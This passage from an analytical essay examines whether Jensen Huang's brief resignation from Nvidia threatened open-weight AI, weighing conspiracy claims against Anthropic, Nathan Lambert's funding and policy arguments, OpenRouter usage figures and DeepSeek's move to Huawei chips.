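In the short run, though, the scandal looked bad for Anthropic. On the day of the resignation, Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO just got harder after Jensen Huang’s dramatic exit*, reported that investors thought the company's own business was intact but that the broader AI story was under new strain. Huang had promoted the AI boom to Wall Street, where Anthropic was about to raise money. Its target valuation in October was about $2 trillion, according to 鲍's article, compared with the $1.4 trillion in Bolt's column a month later. These figures came from different reports, and many things can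 lower a valuation in a month, but they don't suggest that Anthropic gained from the scandal.

Anthropic's share price doesn't settle the matter either. The company was due to begin trading on Thursday 19 November, two days after Nvidia's board refused to take Huang back. The board reversed its decision on Monday 23 November. Within its first week, Anthropic was trading below its offer price, and 24/7 Wall St. linked the drop to competition from cheaper open-weight models. The drop is consistent with Olson's argument but also with a general retreat from AI shares, and two days of trading without Huang are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

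Nvidia's investments complicate the rivalry further. Siegler (2026) pointed out in *Big Tech's Anthropic Bonanza • Jensen's Path Back* that Nvidia owns a large stake in Anthropic. It had also committed $30 billion to OpenAI. Both labs need Nvidia's chips, and OpenAI was counting on its money, so neither would gain much from disorder at the company.

OpenAI fits the story especially badly. It signed the July letter, while Anthropic did not. On 16 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Semafor event that Huang had "long been a hero of mine". Asked whether Nvidia should take Huang back, Altman said he didn't know enough to answer. He also said the industry would be fine without Huang because demand for AI was so strong. Someone looking for a plot can read satisfaction into that last remark, but a chief executive would also say it to calm investors.

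Closed labs probably stood to gain over several years if Nvidia stopped supporting open models, but to lose immediately from a market shock. Bolt accounted for the long-term gain but not the immediate loss.

### The claim that someone removed Huang on purpose

The most serious accusation is that a rival lab engineered the scandal, and the person usually accused is Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Dellinger (2026) reports in *Sam Altman (Who Knows a Thing or Two About Getting Fired)* that people on X began to say Clark was behind the reporting that led to Huang's resignation, and that some well-known figures passed the idea on. Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of the games company Epic, reposted an accusation that named Clark. He also wrote that the original claims seemed to have come from "a single competing Big Tech lobbyist". The venture capitalist Vin Sachidananda spread a similar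 accusation. Masad shared a thread about supposed connections between Clark, Anthropic and the articles, but said he wasn't endorsing its conclusions. Sacks raised the possibility of a coordinated effort and suggested that safety advocates aligned with Anthropic stood to gain.

Dellinger found that the evidence against Clark consists largely of his earlier professional dealings with one of the New York Times reporters who worked on the story. Senior people at AI companies routinely talk to technology reporters, so the same kind of evidence would implicate executives at most of Nvidia's competitors and quite a few at Nvidia.

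Bolt's column also reproduces a post by AF Post, a news account on X, which says that Anthropic paid $1.63 million to two lobbying firms with ties to Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The post adds that a memo Rubio wrote on 30 March led to Huang's downfall, and that the administration then closed the loophole that had let Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips abroad. The link between the payments and the memo is implied but not stated.

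The payments show that Anthropic wanted access to powerful people, but not that its lobbyists mentioned Alice Huang or knew about her. Buying access is also normal in this industry, as Jensen Huang's own dinner at Mar-a-Lago suggests. The memo's date also weakens the theory, because Rubio wrote it almost four months before Huang's public campaign for open weights and the July letter. If the memo did start the process, the process can't have begun as a response to either. Anthropic and Huang had clashed over chip sales to China for years, so a quarrel about exports would fit the date better, but then the affair would have little to do with open models.

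Trump's advisers had reportedly briefed him about Alice Huang before the first article appeared, so the suspicion already existed inside the government and a lobbyist would not have had to invent it. Someone could still have tipped off a reporter or chosen a damaging moment to do so. The Watcher's Archive describes the stronger version of the leak theory roughly as follows: someone held damaging information, decided when to release it and used the resulting pressure to make Huang's position impossible. Such leaks do happen. Because newspapers protect their sources, the lack of a named leaker neither proves nor disproves the theory, but it gives no one grounds to name Clark.

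A leaker also could not have invented the conduct, because Huang admitted being unfaithful, reportedly with an executive of one of Nvidia's customers. In *The Only People Who Benefit From A Conspiracy Against Jensen Huang*, MacLeod (2026) added that he had reportedly had affairs with two subordinates, and thought these basic facts were straightforward enough to make a conspiracy unnecessary. MacLeod writes for Aftermath, a site critical of the AI industry, but this point doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of AI. Nvidia made matters worse with its own first statement, which called the contact routine.

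If anyone engineered Huang's fall, people inside the government are more plausible suspects than Anthropic. Dellinger noted that the hawks in the Washington Post's report already had reasons to want Huang gone. *Jensen Huang Spy Story Is a Hoax* (Klippenstein, 2026), which relies on unnamed sources, blamed Rubio for exaggerating preliminary intelligence. If Klippenstein is right, powerful people did help to bring Huang down, and Sacks was right to be suspicious of how it happened. But Rubio's quarrel with Huang was about China, and nothing in Klippenstein's account requires Anthropic's involvement or a plan to restrict open weights.

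Dellinger's article quotes no reply from Clark or Anthropic to the accusation. Silence is hard to interpret, since a company about to go public has good reason to avoid a public argument about spies and adultery. Bolt conceded that Anthropic's involvement "remains speculation", though he called the timing "certainly convenient". The Watcher's Archive rated coordinated removal as unproven. It observed that Nvidia's announcement and its filing with regulators record a resignation but don't attribute it to any agency or rival. Neither document describes the directors' discussions.

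The idea of a war between open AI and a few powerful men outlasted the resignation. On 24 November, the day after Huang got his job back, Fox News Radio's *Jensen Huang* (2026) asked whether AI would be "open and free" or controlled by a handful of Silicon Valley oligarchs, and listed Huang, Altman and Amodei as the titans fighting over it. Huang is an odd fit for the side of ordinary people. Those who run their own models may not depend on OpenAI or Anthropic, but most still buy or rent their chips from Nvidia.

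## The argument that open-weight developers would lose money and political protection

Two days after Huang resigned, Nathan Lambert (2026) called the resignation a major setback for open models in the United States in *Open-source AI without Jensen*. He expected their developers to lose Nvidia's money and an ally who could stop hostile policies early. His argument did not depend on a plot or a federal ban. Lambert, who helped build the Allen Institute's Olmo models and writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, was arguing for his own field.

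### Nvidia's money without its founder

Lambert accepted that Nvidia would still want open models, which keep it from depending on a few giant customers, but he doubted that anyone else at the company would pursue that interest as Huang had. Nvidia could train models itself, pay outsiders to do it, buy those outsiders or rent them chips cheaply, and nobody knows which of these would produce a healthy market. Lambert called this a tricky puzzle, rather than an engineering problem that a company can solve through sustained work. Huang had spent heavily on all of these options. Lambert saw that as a founder's bet and thought the funding would "very likely dry up".

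He expected a new chief executive to focus first on steadying Nvidia and delivering what it had promised customers over the next 24 months. The company might also lose more senior people to smuggling investigations or to rivals. An executive in that position gets blamed immediately for a late shipment, but hardly at all for dropping a project that might pay off in five years.

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis had made a similar forecast on the day of the resignation, in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*. The technology commentator Michael Parekh summarized it in *AI: The World Without the Kingmaker* (2026). SemiAnalysis thought that professional managers might give Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models, a lower priority. It also pointed to a loss largely unrelated to funding. Nvidia's engineers work with Chinese labs that publish software tuned for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Programmers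 elsewhere then build that software into vLLM and SGLang, two free programs that companies use to run open models. If the cooperation ended, Western users of open models could get fewer answers from the same hardware.

Colette Kress's record as chief financial officer partly supported the idea that Nvidia would spend less. Parekh, citing The Information, wrote that she had resisted some of Huang's riskiest deals. Parekh concluded that signed deals looked safe but new ones would be slower and smaller.

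However, Kress had also resisted a proposed $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI, and Nvidia was offering up to $105 billion of credit support for OpenAI's campus in Ohio. So a more careful Nvidia would also have cost OpenAI, a closed lab, a great deal of money. The cuts would probably still have hurt open-weight developers more, because OpenAI can find other lenders more easily than a start-up with one or two models.

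### Why open models are not yet a commodity

Lambert thought the timing was bad because the open-model business is young. Developers are still finding out who will pay for open models and whether the income justifies training the next one. He was hopeful about companies that take an open model, train it further on their own data and keep the result, but he said nobody yet knows how big that market is.

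His less hopeful point was that open weights should, in principle, make AI very cheap, because any company with chips can host the same model. Suppose a million tokens of output cost a host $1 in chip time. If the host charges $3, a competitor can download the same file and charge $2, and others can undercut that until the price is not far above $1. The model is then a commodity, and customers pay for little more than the hardware.

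This only works if the competitor can get chips. During a shortage, a host that charges $2 attracts more customers than it can serve, so neither it nor anyone else has a reason to cut prices. Lambert said this was happening in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much capacity that start-ups hosting open models struggled to get enough, and those start-ups competed very little on margins. He took DeepSeek's release of its inference software, DeepInfer, as evidence that the margins can be enormous. In an article of 28 October, he had suggested watching those margins, because a fall would show that the system was starting to work.

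Open models can still be cheaper than closed ones. Kimi K3 launched at less than a third of Fable 5's price per output token. Lambert claims that customers aren't getting the full saving that open weights make possible, and that this gives the closed labs time.

Those labs also benefit from scale. A processor has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, but it can use the same reading for many customers at once, so a busy service pays less per answer than a quiet one. The largest labs can also design their models, data centers and chips to suit each other. Lambert thought these advantages would let the closed labs win as long as chips were scarce.

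Some hosts of open models are now large, though. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* put traffic at one host, Fireworks, at more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for programmers was handling at the end of March. The figures are from different dates, and OpenAI's excludes ChatGPT. Still, a host with that much traffic can spread its costs over many customers. If several hosts reach that size, the closed labs' advantage will depend more on the quality of their models.

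Under Huang, Nvidia was filling the large labs' orders that left the start-ups short of chips, but it also supported the "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave that rent out Nvidia chips. Nvidia promised some of them a minimum income, or guaranteed the rent on their data centers, so that they could borrow as cheaply as much safer companies. Parekh reported that SemiAnalysis put the guaranteed minimums at $36 billion and warned of a possible "large contraction" if the support ended.

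That would matter to companies that host open models, because they need somewhere to rent chips besides Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The effect is indirect, since neoclouds also rent to the frontier labs. But losing chip capacity could hurt open models more than losing a few grants, and the capacity would be harder for anyone outside Nvidia to replace.

### Huang as political protection

According to Lambert, Huang's support and protection had given open-model companies time to work out their business. He said that Huang was willing to use his power and would stop trouble early. This claim is the hardest in the essay to check because Lambert didn't name a bill, order or rule that Huang had stopped. However, a private conversation that ended a proposal early would leave little evidence.

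In the near term, he worried about a badly written state law, followed by a national one. He saw political support surging, mainly among Democrats, for candidates who want to regulate AI, and he thought many of them assumed that open models are unsafe without knowing much about their benefits. A state law could have effects well beyond that state, because a developer who posts a file online can't easily keep it from that state's residents.

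Lambert added that the benefits of open models are hard to show to legislators, because the most valuable uses run on private machines where nobody outside the company can count them, while cyberattacks make the news. He also thought a restriction would be easy to impose but its effects would be hard to undo. By the time Congress repealed it, power would have concentrated in a few companies and researchers would have lost years of safety work. This is a good reason for caution, but supporters of restrictions can make a similar argument, since nobody can recall published weights.

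Lambert had been warning of a crisis since the summer. On 12 July, he wrote in *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026) that the White House was reportedly discussing an executive order on open models. He expected the order to cover only Chinese models and government use, but feared it would lead to further restrictions. He thought the most likely next step was a ban or indefinite delay for any open-weight model clearly stronger than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. He expected an open model to match Claude Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, soon, and thought the alarm would be enough to cause such a ban or delay within six months.

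Two disputes were adding to the pressure for a ban. One was about how people could misuse strong open models, which Lambert considered a real and difficult question. The other was about distillation. Anthropic had complained that Chinese companies were training on Claude's answers, and Lambert accused it of regulatory capture. He thought the remedies under discussion would mostly protect Anthropic from competition, and argued that if its models were as powerful as it said, it should be able to secure its own service. He also said that Anthropic was in effect asking for a ban on nearly all Chinese open-weight models. Two weeks later, Dario Amodei publicly opposed such a ban.

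Lambert also argued that an American ban would not work. If China didn't ban the same models, criminals could still download them, and the ban would mainly stop people who obey the law. He thought only a global agreement could limit how capable open models become.

The following months partly tested his warning. By 30 October, Lambert judged in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, had reached the level of Mythos. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. Researchers at Epoch AI had used the model to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox. But an attacker still has to lure people to such a page, and Lambert knew of no major hack that relied on a popular Chinese open-weight model.

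The kind of model Lambert had feared in July came out, and Washington did not ban it. Huang's campaign may have been the reason. Or officials may never have been as close to a ban as Lambert thought, or may have been willing to act only after a serious attack. By November he was putting more weight on an attack, calling a major hack with a Chinese open model "a matter of when, not if". He presented no evidence that distinguishes between these explanations, and how much Huang's protection mattered depends on which one is right.

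That protection was recent. In the July essay, Lambert complained that open models lacked a "central economic champion", nine days before Huang's interview defending the Chinese models. Open-weight developers had managed for years without Huang campaigning for them. They stood to lose something valuable, but they had not built their businesses around it.

*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel et al., 2026) also predicted tougher policy, with restrictions on China coming much faster once Huang was gone. It discussed AI and chips in general, and the one bill it singled out, RASA, had already passed the House while Huang was in charge. The SemiAnalysis forecast is therefore better evidence about chip exports than about open weights.

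### An American lab at the frontier

In July Lambert had proposed that an American company release an open model as strong as the best Chinese ones, so that officials would stop treating open weights as a Chinese problem. He suggested Microsoft, Meta and Reflection AI. Until then, he wanted everyone outside the frontier labs to form a coalition and lobby. The coalition appeared within two weeks, with the July letter, which Interconnects AI later signed.

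The strong American model had not appeared by November, and Lambert now called a frontier open-model lab in the United States the "only lasting solution". He thought Nvidia's Nemotron team had the right ambition and good people but had not finished the job. He considered Inkling 2 Small, from Mira Murati's start-up Thinking Machines Lab, the best Western open-weight model in some time, but still far behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Murati was formerly OpenAI's technology chief.

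Money alone may not close that gap. Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, asked Dylan Patel, head of SemiAnalysis, why nobody had spent a few billion dollars on an open model better than Kimi or DeepSeek. Patel answered that the obstacle was talent. He said most of the best researchers work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the rest are spread over a hundred start-ups. He thought Moonshot's staff were probably as good as those at the American labs, but that Moonshot lacked computing power.

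Lambert quoted this exchange and agreed with it completely, but it weakens the first half of his essay. If a few billion dollars can't buy a frontier open model, losing Nvidia's billions is less of a disaster. He connected the two by arguing that talented people follow whoever leads a movement, and that Huang had helped to start this one. Even so, he conceded that Huang was still losing by many measures.

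Patel's explanation, talent, is incomplete too. He said DeepMind and Meta had regularly fallen behind the best Chinese labs despite spending more, but he also listed both among the places where the best people work. A lab probably needs good researchers, a lot of chips, and managers who let the researchers use the chips. Huang could supply the chips more easily than the other two.

Lambert also wrote that open-weight developers needed someone who would "pick up the phone" in a crisis. He thought the most likely candidates were Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. He had heard that Thinking Machines' next funding round, at a $40 billion valuation, was nearly complete, but he didn't think it would keep the company near the closed frontier for long, and he asked whom Murati would call for the round after that.

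### The deals under discussion in mid-November

A few days later, the Financial Times listed four deals that people had expected Nvidia to lead or join: investments in Thinking Machines Lab and Groq, a possible partnership with Reflection AI, and the $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face. It said it was unclear whether a new chief executive would keep up Huang's pace. Slashdot quoted the article at length on 18 November.

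The deals were at very different stages. Nvidia had agreed in early September to buy Hugging Face, so a successor could have stopped the purchase only by abandoning a public agreement. In October Constantin described the talks with Reflection as early and said that one option was an "acqui-hire", in which Nvidia would take on Reflection's staff and technology without buying the company, and so avoid a lengthy review. Reflection had released its first model, Beam, that month.

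Of the four companies, Thinking Machines and Reflection train open-weight models, Hugging Face distributes them, and Groq designs inference chips and runs open models for customers. If all four deals had collapsed, the two developers would have needed other investors, but the other two companies would still have had their existing products, Hugging Face's website and Groq's chips.

Some of these deals would also have made open-weight AI more dependent on Nvidia. A developer that Nvidia absorbs can't later take money from AMD, and Nvidia would own the main website where its competitors publish their models. Losing Huang's money would have set back the companies that expected it, but might have left the field a little more independent.

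Most of the people the Financial Times interviewed anonymously expected power to concentrate. A venture capitalist who had invested alongside Nvidia said a less generous Nvidia could leave the world with far fewer model providers. A senior figure at an AI lab expected more of the world's computing power to end up with the frontier labs and the largest cloud companies, and thought this would be good for the labs. Another at a leading AI company called Huang "an enemy of the frontier labs", because Huang wanted models to become a commodity so that Nvidia would keep the best position in the industry.

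These people know the business, but they also have money in it. The venture capitalist's holdings become more valuable when Nvidia joins a funding round. The lab employees had less reason to exaggerate, since saying that a company gains from a rival's disgrace does not flatter it. A fourth person made the more moderate prediction that open-weight models would survive but progress more slowly without their largest financial backer.

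The article also quoted Elon Musk, who had written on X that many of Huang's deals were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract" and that Nvidia would lose at least some of them. The Financial Times placed the remark after its list of start-ups, but Musk had begun by praising how Huang ran Nvidia's supply chain, so he most likely meant deals with the companies that make Nvidia's memory and chips. If one of those suppliers stopped giving Nvidia priority, it would hurt everyone who buys Nvidia's processors, including closed labs. The remark is therefore weak evidence about Reflection or Thinking Machines.

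These were all forecasts. No account from that week mentions an open-model project that Nvidia had stopped, a budget it had cut or a start-up deal it had dropped. The closest to a concrete warning was The Information's *Nscale, Firmus Deals Hinge on Nvidia Extending Investment Sprint*, and Nscale and Firmus build data centers rather than models. But some neoclouds were reacting. One executive told The Information that Huang's exit had made the company consider Google and AMD chips, which it had avoided for fear of offending him, Parekh reported.

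Kress ran Nvidia for eleven days, too short a time to test a prediction about years of funding. By early December the company was promoting new open models again, including Nemotron 4 Super (Martindale, 2026, *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super*). But Huang was back in charge by then, so the announcement doesn't show what another chief executive would have done.

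## The argument that open-weight AI does not depend on Huang

Lambert doubted that anyone else at Nvidia would pursue open models as hard as Huang had. Others thought the company's commercial interest would be enough. In *Will Jensen Huang's downfall tip scales against open-source AI*, on 13 November, the South China Morning Post concluded that Nvidia's incentives would probably outlast Huang. A broader version of the argument hardly relies on Nvidia's goodwill, because the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies that publish them without Nvidia's money.

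### Nvidia and Hugging Face in Huang's absence

In September, Huang said that open models already drove half of Nvidia's business, according to *Hugging Face太重要，绝不能落入英伟达手中？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. That share is hard to check because a cloud company can run closed and open models on the same chips. But even if the true share was only 25%, open models would have accounted for about $24 billion of sales in the quarter to July, which any successor would have wanted to protect.

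However, Nvidia earns as much from a server that runs Moonshot's Kimi as from one that runs its own Nemotron. A successor who wanted to cut spending could therefore welcome open models, let Moonshot and DeepSeek pay for training them, and stop funding American ones.

Colette Kress, the interim chief, said on the 17 November earnings call that she did not intend to change course. IT168's *英伟达最新表态* (2026) reported that she reaffirmed Nvidia's commitment to open models and described its plans to expand Hugging Face after the purchase. This is the best direct evidence against the forecast that Nvidia would lose interest. But Kress was reading prepared remarks to nervous investors, and general support for open models doesn't commit a company to any particular budget.

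On the day of the resignation, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder and chief executive, wrote on X that he wished none of it had happened and promised that "we'll keep fighting for open-source AI, harder than ever", according to Sunil's *Hugging Face CEO vows to fight for open-source AI* (2026).

Delangue was not neutral. He was selling his company to Nvidia, so he was unlikely to announce that open-weight AI had no future. Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that the deal included about $11.9 billion in cash for shareholders and up to $1 billion in stock to retain employees.

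His company's history is better evidence than his promise. Hugging Face was founded in 2016, and in 2025 it turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia. By September 2026, before Nvidia owned it, it had more than 18 million developers and three million models on its site. Huang said Hugging Face then approached Nvidia about a sale. He said he would have preferred it to stay independent, but that other bidders were interested. If a new chief executive had dropped the deal, Hugging Face would probably have found another buyer or stayed independent.

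The purchase also faced a threat unrelated to Huang's private life. Reuters had reported in October that the Justice Department was asking how the deal would affect competition, and some people wanted regulators to stop it. The Register, a technology news site, compared Nvidia to a carmaker buying both the main fuel distributor and the main school for mechanics. It warned that Nvidia could quietly favor its own chips, for example by subsidizing computing time or writing better documentation for them.

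Huang had promised that Hugging Face would stay open to everyone and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it. During the eleven days he was away, he had no power to keep that promise. But open-weight developers who worry about that should also worry about the purchase, which would outlast any chief executive.

### The rival chip makers

The most general form of the argument came after Huang had returned. On 3 December, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of the Yale School of Management and Henriques (2026) argued in *Chipping away at the myth of the indispensable company* that no executive is indispensable. They thought Wall Street, Silicon Valley and Washington had behaved for a month as though American AI depended on one person. They also thought people were underestimating the other American companies that make chips for training and running AI, and described Nvidia's lead as "narrowing fast".

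Nvidia's revenue doubled in its latest quarter, which casts some doubt on the claim that its lead is shrinking quickly. The company could still be losing ground if the market grew faster than its sales, but the claim needs market share figures to support it.

Sonnenfeld and Henriques are more convincing about what investors feared. They argued that the panic was mostly about finance, since Nvidia had become a lender and guarantor to much of the industry. Besides its shareholdings and its support for OpenAI's Ohio campus, it backed up to $125 billion of a $500 billion program to finance computing infrastructure. They also pointed out that Nvidia had already halved its initial commitment to OpenAI and, in late August, paused some of its credit support for cloud companies. Huang was in charge both times, so some of the cuts that people feared in November might have come even if he had stayed.

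If Nvidia had stronger rivals, a company hosting open-weight models from DeepSeek or Mistral could buy its chips elsewhere. The main obstacle has been CUDA, the programming system Nvidia introduced in 2006. Most AI software relies on it, and moving that software to another maker's chips takes skilled people a long time.

AI may be removing the obstacle to switching chip suppliers. 虎嗅网's *后黄仁勋时代* (2026) reports that, before its share sale, Anthropic told investors that Claude Mythos had moved an inference task to AMD processors in about three days. The same work used to take dozens of engineers six to twelve months. The article cautions that this was a single narrow task, far from moving an entire system. Anthropic also benefits if Nvidia looks replaceable, because it buys Nvidia's chips. But if the result holds up on larger systems, a small company that hosts open models could switch suppliers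 without hiring a large team.

The same article gives a reason to think Huang mattered personally. Nvidia accounted for 19 percent of the 2025 revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips. Nvidia used about 60 percent of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. The article says the relationship rested on 30 years of trust, and that TSMC might divide its capacity differently without Huang.

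Losing production slots at TSMC would be bad for Nvidia, but the effect on open models is less clear. TSMC would still have the same factories and would give those slots to AMD, Google or Amazon, so the world would have roughly as many AI chips. AMD sells to anyone, but Google and Amazon could keep more of their chips for themselves and the big labs. Jaipragas (2026), in *‘Emperor’ Huang’s downfall may blow US-China AI race wide open*, optimistically suggested that some setbacks for Nvidia might encourage competition and help the West keep its lead over China.

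### Chinese and Western open-weight models compared

On 27 October, two days before the first report about Alice Huang, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58. The top open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, only four points behind Google's best entry, Gemini 4 Argon.

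Moonshot had promised to release the weights of K3.1 Pro but had not yet done so. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 were the leading models that people could download. All three developers are Chinese. Lambert placed his Western favorite, Inkling 2 Small, far behind K3.1 Pro.

The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model was 3 points on the old index and 12 on the new one. One likely reason is that Artificial Analysis now bases 60 percent of the score on questions or answers that it keeps private. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are. The new version also has different coding and science tasks, and closed models may be better at those. Either way, the gap existed while Huang was still at Nvidia and spending heavily, so his support had not closed it.

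### How widely people use them

The best public figures on use come from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many companies' models through one connection. From 16 to 22 November, it processed 210 trillion tokens. Six of the nine most used models were Chinese, and they processed 111 trillion, or 53 percent of the total. The other three, all American, processed 19 trillion. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports these figures and says Chinese models had led for 30 weeks in a row.

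The streak therefore began around the start of May, eleven weeks before Huang defended Chinese models in an interview, so programmers had adopted them before he started campaigning.

The week also fell entirely within Huang's absence. Total traffic rose 8 percent, and traffic to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017, the most popular model, rose 16 percent to 65 trillion tokens. Combined traffic to the six Chinese models fell by nearly 7 percent, but nobody has suggested that the scandal at Nvidia drove programmers away. A single week can't reveal a slow loss of funding, but it does show that the models kept working and people kept using them.

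Yicai Global points out that OpenRouter's numbers exclude traffic on the developers' own services, on the large clouds and in consumer apps, which leaves out most use of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models. They also exclude downloaded models that people run privately. Programmers who use OpenRouter can switch models easily, so they probably care more about price than most customers do, which favors cheap models. A ranking by country also doesn't separate open-weight models from closed ones, although DeepSeek has published the weights of its leading model.

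Spending on OpenRouter is distributed quite differently from traffic. 刘 (2026) reports in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* that the largest category, writing software to a specification, accounts for 16.2 percent of all spending. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received 22 percent of that money and Kimi K3.1 Pro 10.1 percent. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017, the model with the most traffic, received 5.2 percent, less than a quarter of Claude's share. Roger Sheng, an analyst at Gartner, attributed the Chinese models' popularity on OpenRouter to their low cost.

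Cheap models are good for users, and they support the claim that open-weight AI has a large following that doesn't depend on Huang. Because the models are cheap, developers need money from somewhere else to train the next one, but DeepSeek and Moonshot don't have to get it from Nvidia.

### DeepSeek on Huawei chips

Chinese developers have relied on Nvidia more for hardware than for money, and DeepSeek has begun to reduce its reliance on that hardware. On 1 December it published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend processors, designed by the Chinese company Huawei. DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 hardware was already handling substantial user traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

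DeepSeek also released measurements from two hours of operation. The average request contained about 98,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. For half of the requests, the first token of the answer arrived within 277 milliseconds. The rest of each answer arrived at about 138 tokens per second, much faster than people can read.

The first of those times is less impressive than it sounds because most of the input came from a cache, where the system keeps the results of processing text for earlier requests. A programmer who asks ten questions about the same files sends those files ten times, but the chips do the heavy computation only once. DeepSeek also chose the two hours, and "substantial" traffic could be a tenth of the total or most of it. Even so, a popular model is serving paying customers at good speed on chips that Nvidia didn't make.

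DeepSeek and Huawei have strong reasons to keep working together. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), an October article in SemiAnalysis, explained that DeepSeek can't buy all the computing power it needs, while Huawei has no leading AI lab of its own to prove that its chips work. DeepSeek supplies the demanding models and the engineers, and Huawei supplies the hardware. Shan and Patel expected DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's system by 2028, or even 2027. In 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), someone close to DeepSeek said that working with Ascend and other Chinese chips was one of the company's priorities for the year.

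DeepSeek has also shared expertise with Nvidia. The same article repeats a story that Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese start-up 01.AI, told on a podcast. Lee said Huang once visited DeepSeek to ask its young engineers for help with a data-movement bottleneck in Nvidia's chips, and they suggested design changes. Lee gave no date, and the article's estimate is late 2024. The anecdote is secondhand but consistent with DeepSeek's published code, which supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips as well as Huawei's.

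However, the evidence for Huawei is about running models, which takes far less computing power than training them. 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) summarizes financial research predicting that Ascend chips will run models for users while Nvidia chips train new ones. Each Ascend chip that takes over some traffic would then free an Nvidia chip for training, but Chinese developers would still want Nvidia's hardware for their next models, even if Huawei's chips could run all the current ones.

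### American developers and American users

Lambert's warning was about the United States, and the Chinese evidence doesn't refute it. American start-ups can't all count on a hedge fund or on Huawei, and several were counting on Nvidia. The usage figures support him. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) names the three American models in OpenRouter's top nine: OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Only Nemotron has published weights. Kress boasted on the earnings call that it was the most used American open model on OpenRouter. The claim was meant to reassure people, but it also shows how much of the American effort is concentrated in one company.

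Nvidia's work on Nemotron is modest so far. None of the American models made the top four on OpenRouter, so Nemotron 3 Ultra handled less than a sixth of the traffic of DeepSeek's leading model. If Nvidia had stopped work on it, most OpenRouter customers would not have noticed. The loss would have affected people who want a model from an American developer, such as a defense contractor that can't use Chinese software, and anyone who hoped that the United States would catch up.

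These developers depended on Nvidia's money, which is different from depending on Huang. A new chief executive with the same balance sheet and the same interest in selling chips could have kept funding them. Lambert judged that a successor would not have done so, and the only evidence against that is Kress's word.

A US ban on Chinese models is the harder problem. In July, Axios reported that Trump administration officials and American labs were pressing Washington to shut them out. DeepSeek could keep publishing from Hangzhou, but American banks and hospitals would have to comply. An order that covered services like OpenRouter would block the models that accounted for more than half of the traffic in that November week.

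The popularity of Chinese models makes a ban on them more costly, because American companies would have to pay more for AI while their foreign competitors kept using the cheap models. It could also make a ban easier to pass, since few American developers would lose sales. Under a ban, Americans who wanted open weights would have to use Western models, and the most used American one belongs to Nvidia.

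## What the reports about DeepSeek and Nvidia chips establish

ZeroHedge's story about a spy, Nvidia's chips and DeepSeek's open weights relied on one article, The Information's *Alice Huang’s Companies Invested in DeepSeek, Promising Nvidia Chips*, published on 12 November, the day Jensen Huang resigned. Citing three people with direct knowledge of the matter, The Information reported that a network of companies tied to Alice Huang had recently invested in DeepSeek.

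The report describes an investment and a promise, but no public evidence shows that her companies delivered any chips to DeepSeek. The Taiwanese edition of The Epoch Times, which relayed the story the next day, said the investors hoped to supply the chips. DeepSeek doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the report.

Chinese company records don't show whether the investment took place. On 20 November, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) named some of the investors in DeepSeek's second funding round, including Tencent, the battery maker CATL, China Mobile and IDG Capital. It named no company from Alice Huang's network, but a small investor could have taken part through one of the funds.

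DeepSeek had reason to want what she was offering. According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on more Chinese chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. Until those chips arrived and worked well, DeepSeek probably still needed Nvidia's to train its largest models.

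Alice Huang had offered this kind of access before. In early 2025, while seeking money for a data center in Southeast Asia, she and her business partner Kang Wei told potential backers that getting Nvidia processors would not be a problem and named Alibaba as a customer, according to a Financial Times report relayed in China Money Network's *Nvidia Chip Pitch Tied to China Scrutiny as Alice Huang Cited Alibaba* (2026). This makes it more plausible that her companies made DeepSeek a similar promise, but people who raise money this way often promise more than they can deliver.

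### What the chip figures count

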